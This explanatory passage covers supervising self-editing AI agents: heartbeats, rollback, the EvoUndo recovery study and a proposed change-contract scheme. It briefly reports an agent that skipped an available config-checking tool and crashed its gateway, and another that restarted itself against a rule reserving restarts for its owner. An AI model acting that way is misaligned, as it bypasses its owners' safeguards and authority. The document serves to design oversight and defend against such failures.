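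Held-out tasks should also be run before an edit is adopted, although they take more compute and a small set gives only a rough score. An agent that truly solves 80% of tasks will usually score between about 69% and 91% on a set of 50, so a drop of five percentage points could easily go unnoticed. With 500 tasks the range narrows to roughly 76% to 84%, but the test takes about ten times the compute.

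### Heartbeats and rollback

A heartbeat is a signal that the agent sends at regular intervals. If the agent sends one every minute and the supervisor allows three minutes of silence, the supervisor will detect a stopped agent within about three minutes.

If the main loop sends the signal between steps, one slow call to a language model can look like a crash. Sending it from a background thread avoids this, but the signal will then continue even when the main loop is stuck. One solution is for the thread to include the number of cycles the main loop has completed. The supervisor can then restart the agent if that number hasn't changed for, say, ten minutes, which leaves time for slow steps.

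The receiver must be outside the agent. OpenClaw's gateway can monitor its chat connections, and by default it checks them every five minutes and treats one as stale after 30 minutes without activity. This monitoring cannot help when the gateway will not start. OpenClaw's *Troubleshooting* also distinguishes a gateway that is running from one that accepts connections. A supervisor that checked only for a running process would miss a gateway that was running but not accepting connections.

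jzOcb's tool combines several safeguards. It saves the old configuration, validates the new one, restarts the gateway and checks its health for up to 30 seconds. If the gateway does not recover, the tool restores the old file. This handles an immediate crash well, but not a fault that appears an hour later.

A supervisor should also stop the agent before restoring anything. In the February case, the first repair failed, and the agent attributed this to a running session that overwrote the repaired file.

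The rescue program also has to survive the restart. *OpenClaw Emergency Rollback* describes a dead man's switch, a background job that intervenes unless something cancels it in time. The instructions warn against a command that stops every process with "openclaw" in its name or path. The rescue job's path contains that word, so the command kills it too.

### Keeping the safeguards out of the agent's reach

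A safeguard is much weaker if the agent can choose whether to use it. jzOcb reports that on 5 February an agent switched its gateway to a model name that did not exist. The checking tool was already available, but the agent used OpenClaw's ordinary configuration tool instead. The gateway kept crashing, and a person had to fix it.

jzOcb nevertheless claims that the AI "doesn't need to cooperate" because the checks are code. The code protects the agent only when something runs it, and in this case the agent was supposed to do so. File permissions would be a stronger safeguard. If only the supervisor's account can write to the live configuration, the agent has to submit each edit to the supervisor.

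Several research systems draw a similar boundary. *RSIHub* (2026) does not commit a proposed edit until it passes a guardrail stage, then tests a clean copy in a protected evaluation. *Eureka* (2026) lets an agent change its tools, prompts and memory, but not the sealed evaluator or the conditions for accepting a change. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing changes in a sandbox against a fixed set of tests. It also recommends requiring a person's approval for any change to permissions, network access, passwords and keys, deployment or the approval process.

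Adding supervisors does not always help. *How I Took Myself Offline* (2026), another account in an agent's own voice, describes an agent that restarted itself from a scheduled job at about 2 a.m., although a rule reserved restarts for its owner. The agent attributes the outage partly to a conflict between the computer's service manager and OpenClaw's own detector for stale processes, which were both trying to manage the gateway. One program should control restarts, and any others should only report problems to it.

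### EvoUndo

Restoring a saved copy is enough to undo an edit that changes only a configuration file. Other edits also affect things outside the file, such as running services, network connections or the order in which tools process a message. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could supply a reliable way to undo such edits.

Before an edit, the system runs a program that saves a record, called a *witness*, of the parts of the old state that recovery will need. A separate recovery program uses the witness to reverse the edit. Suppose an edit changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The witness records that the setting existed and was 30, and the recovery program puts 30 back. If the setting had not existed before the edit, the recovery program would delete it.

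A recovery program can work in one situation and fail in another. If an edit adds a tool named "search", deleting "search" undoes the edit only if there was no earlier tool with that name. EvoUndo therefore repeats the whole cycle from altered starting states:

1. Set up a starting state, such as one that already contains a tool with the same name.
2. Record the witness and apply the edit.
3. Run the recovery program.
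4. Compare the result with the starting state, including the parts the edit should not have touched.

In the main experiment, each edit had to pass in all 10 practice states and in at least 19 of 20 states in each of two hidden sets. One set resembled the practice states, and the other included larger changes, such as unfamiliar settings and conflicting network connections.

Sah and colleagues gave the model 600 tasks and one attempt at each. The edit achieved its purpose in 478 cases, but 197 of those edits failed the recovery test. So about 41% of the edits that improved the agent's capability lacked a reliable way to undo them.

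The model then had up to four attempts to repair each of the 197 recovery programs, with feedback from the tests, but repaired none. When it started afresh each time without feedback, it succeeded in six cases.

To find out why, Sah and colleagues wrote an oracle, a fixed program that builds a recovery program directly from the edit and the old state, using information the model did not have. With the original set of recovery commands, the oracle recovered 48 of the 197 cases. After they added commands for restoring the order of components, event listeners, files and network connections, it recovered 191.

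In 143 cases, then, the main obstacle was that the original commands could not express what the oracle needed to do. In the other 48 cases, the commands were sufficient, but the model lacked precise information about what it had failed to restore. When it received the exact locations and differences, it repaired 38 of them. With the richer commands and only general feedback, it repaired 180 of all 197 cases.

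The edits in this group all improved capability and failed only the recovery test, so the results do not mean that 197 agents stopped running. Conversely, an edit that stops an agent can be very easy to undo, since restoring one deleted line may be enough.

Of the 100 tasks involving configuration changes, 96 edits passed and none failed the recovery test. Configuration changes caused most of the OpenClaw outages. The old settings were often easy to restore, but no outside program did so automatically.

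The experiments used a simulated harness, with simulated settings, tools, files and connections. It did not include outside services or unmanaged processes, and no recovery program can reverse an action such as sending an email. The 41% figure may therefore be quite different for agents in use.

A simpler method also did better in the one direct comparison. Across 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues made an edit, then a valid change, and then tried to undo only the first edit.

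| Method | Successes when the later change affected a different part | Successes when it affected the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved state | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the saved values that the edit changed | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run EvoUndo's recovery program | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

EvoUndo did not succeed on any task where restoring the changed values failed. It is meant for cases where a program cannot save and restore those values directly, but the comparison did not test such cases.

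Restoring the whole state always failed because it erased the later change. That loss may be acceptable when an agent will not start. A supervisor could keep saved values for routine corrections and a full copy of the state for emergencies.

### The HarnessMutation proposal

EvoUndo tests whether a recovery method works, but something still has to decide when to use it. Garralda-Barrio (2026), in *Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition*, proposes that every change to a harness, which he calls a HarnessMutation, should carry a contract with six parts. For the February agent's edit, the contract might have looked like this:

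| Part of the contract | Example |
|---|---|
| Component to change | The setting for messages between chat apps |
| Failure to fix | The agent cannot send a WhatsApp message from Telegram |
| Expected improvement | The message reaches the group |
| What must stay the same | The gateway still starts and accepts messages |
| Test that could prove the change wrong | Start a second gateway with the new file |
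| Conditions for rollback | The live gateway does not respond within 30 seconds |

The test in the fifth row would have exposed the invalid setting without stopping the live gateway. The contract would not have helped if the agent could still write to the file without one.

A component also gains trust in stages. It starts as experimental and can become validated, trusted and then canonical, or the system can mark it as deprecated. This is a sensible defence against delayed failures because a version that passes one test does not immediately replace the others. The system could keep the old version ready until the new one has run without failing through, for example, a week of work and two restarts.

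Garralda-Barrio presents the proposal as a conceptual design and does not test whether it prevents failures. The proposal requires rollback conditions but does not specify how to test that rollback works. EvoUndo's trials could provide such a test.

His suggested scoring formula could also favor a version that never runs. It adds points for task quality, robustness, consistent validation and reusable components, and subtracts points for cost. As with a penalty for every step, a dead version could win with a total of 0 if a working version lost more points for cost than it gained elsewhere. The proposal also constrains safety and robustness, which could exclude the dead version, but a designer would have to include an explicit requirement that the agent runs.

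### A fatal edit that passes the first tests

Suppose an agent sorts a shop's email into folders, under a supervisor that uses all the safeguards in the table. To prevent two copies from running at once, the agent edits its startup code. The new code creates a file called a lock when it starts and deletes the lock when it shuts down normally. If a lock already exists, the code waits for it to disappear.

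The new code parses and loads. The supervisor starts it in a separate process with a clean folder, where the new code sorts ten test emails and shuts down normally. The new code also changes a line of its own code and changes it back. On 50 held-out emails it gets 46 right, the same number as the old version. The supervisor saves the old version and adopts the new one.

Nine days later, the power fails before the agent can delete the lock. When the computer restarts, the agent finds the lock and will wait forever, even though its process is running and has reported no error.

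After three minutes without a heartbeat, the supervisor restarts the agent, which again sends no heartbeat. After three failed starts, the supervisor stops the process and restores the old code, which ignores the lock. The agent is sorting email again about nine minutes after the power returns.

The supervisor should restore only the code in this case, because restoring a full copy from nine days ago would also erase the agent's record of the emails it has sorted since. It should also tell the agent why it removed the new version. Otherwise the agent may notice that the lock is missing and add it again, causing a slower version of OpenClaw's restart loop.

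The supervisor would have caught the fault before adoption if it had killed the test process without warning and restarted it in the same folder. This would have added only a few seconds plus the heartbeat limit to the trial. If the only rollback code had been inside the agent, after the line that waits for the lock, it would never have run.

### A silent failure under the same safeguards

Now suppose the agent makes a different edit to save time. It downloads a copy of the mailbox and sorts the emails there, but a mistake prevents it from sending the changes back to the mail server, so the shop's real inbox stays unsorted.

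This version also parses, loads, starts and edits itself correctly. Its heartbeat arrives every minute and its count of completed cycles rises faster than before, so the supervisor does not roll it back.

The held-out tasks will catch the mistake if the supervisor checks the results in a test mailbox on a real mail server. It will find that the agent has moved none of the emails, and it will reject the edit. If it reads the agent's local copy instead, it may find 47 of 50 emails in the right folders and adopt the edit.

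If the edit does get through, a count of the agent's completed work can still reveal it. Suppose the agent normally moves about 200 emails a day. A day when it moves none is a clear sign of trouble only if new emails arrived as usual. The supervisor therefore needs to compare the number moved with the number received, and it should take both numbers from the mail server.

In this case, the supervisor has to correct the agent's records as well as restore the old code. The records list the backlog of emails as already sorted, so the old code alone would sort new mail properly but leave the backlog in the inbox.
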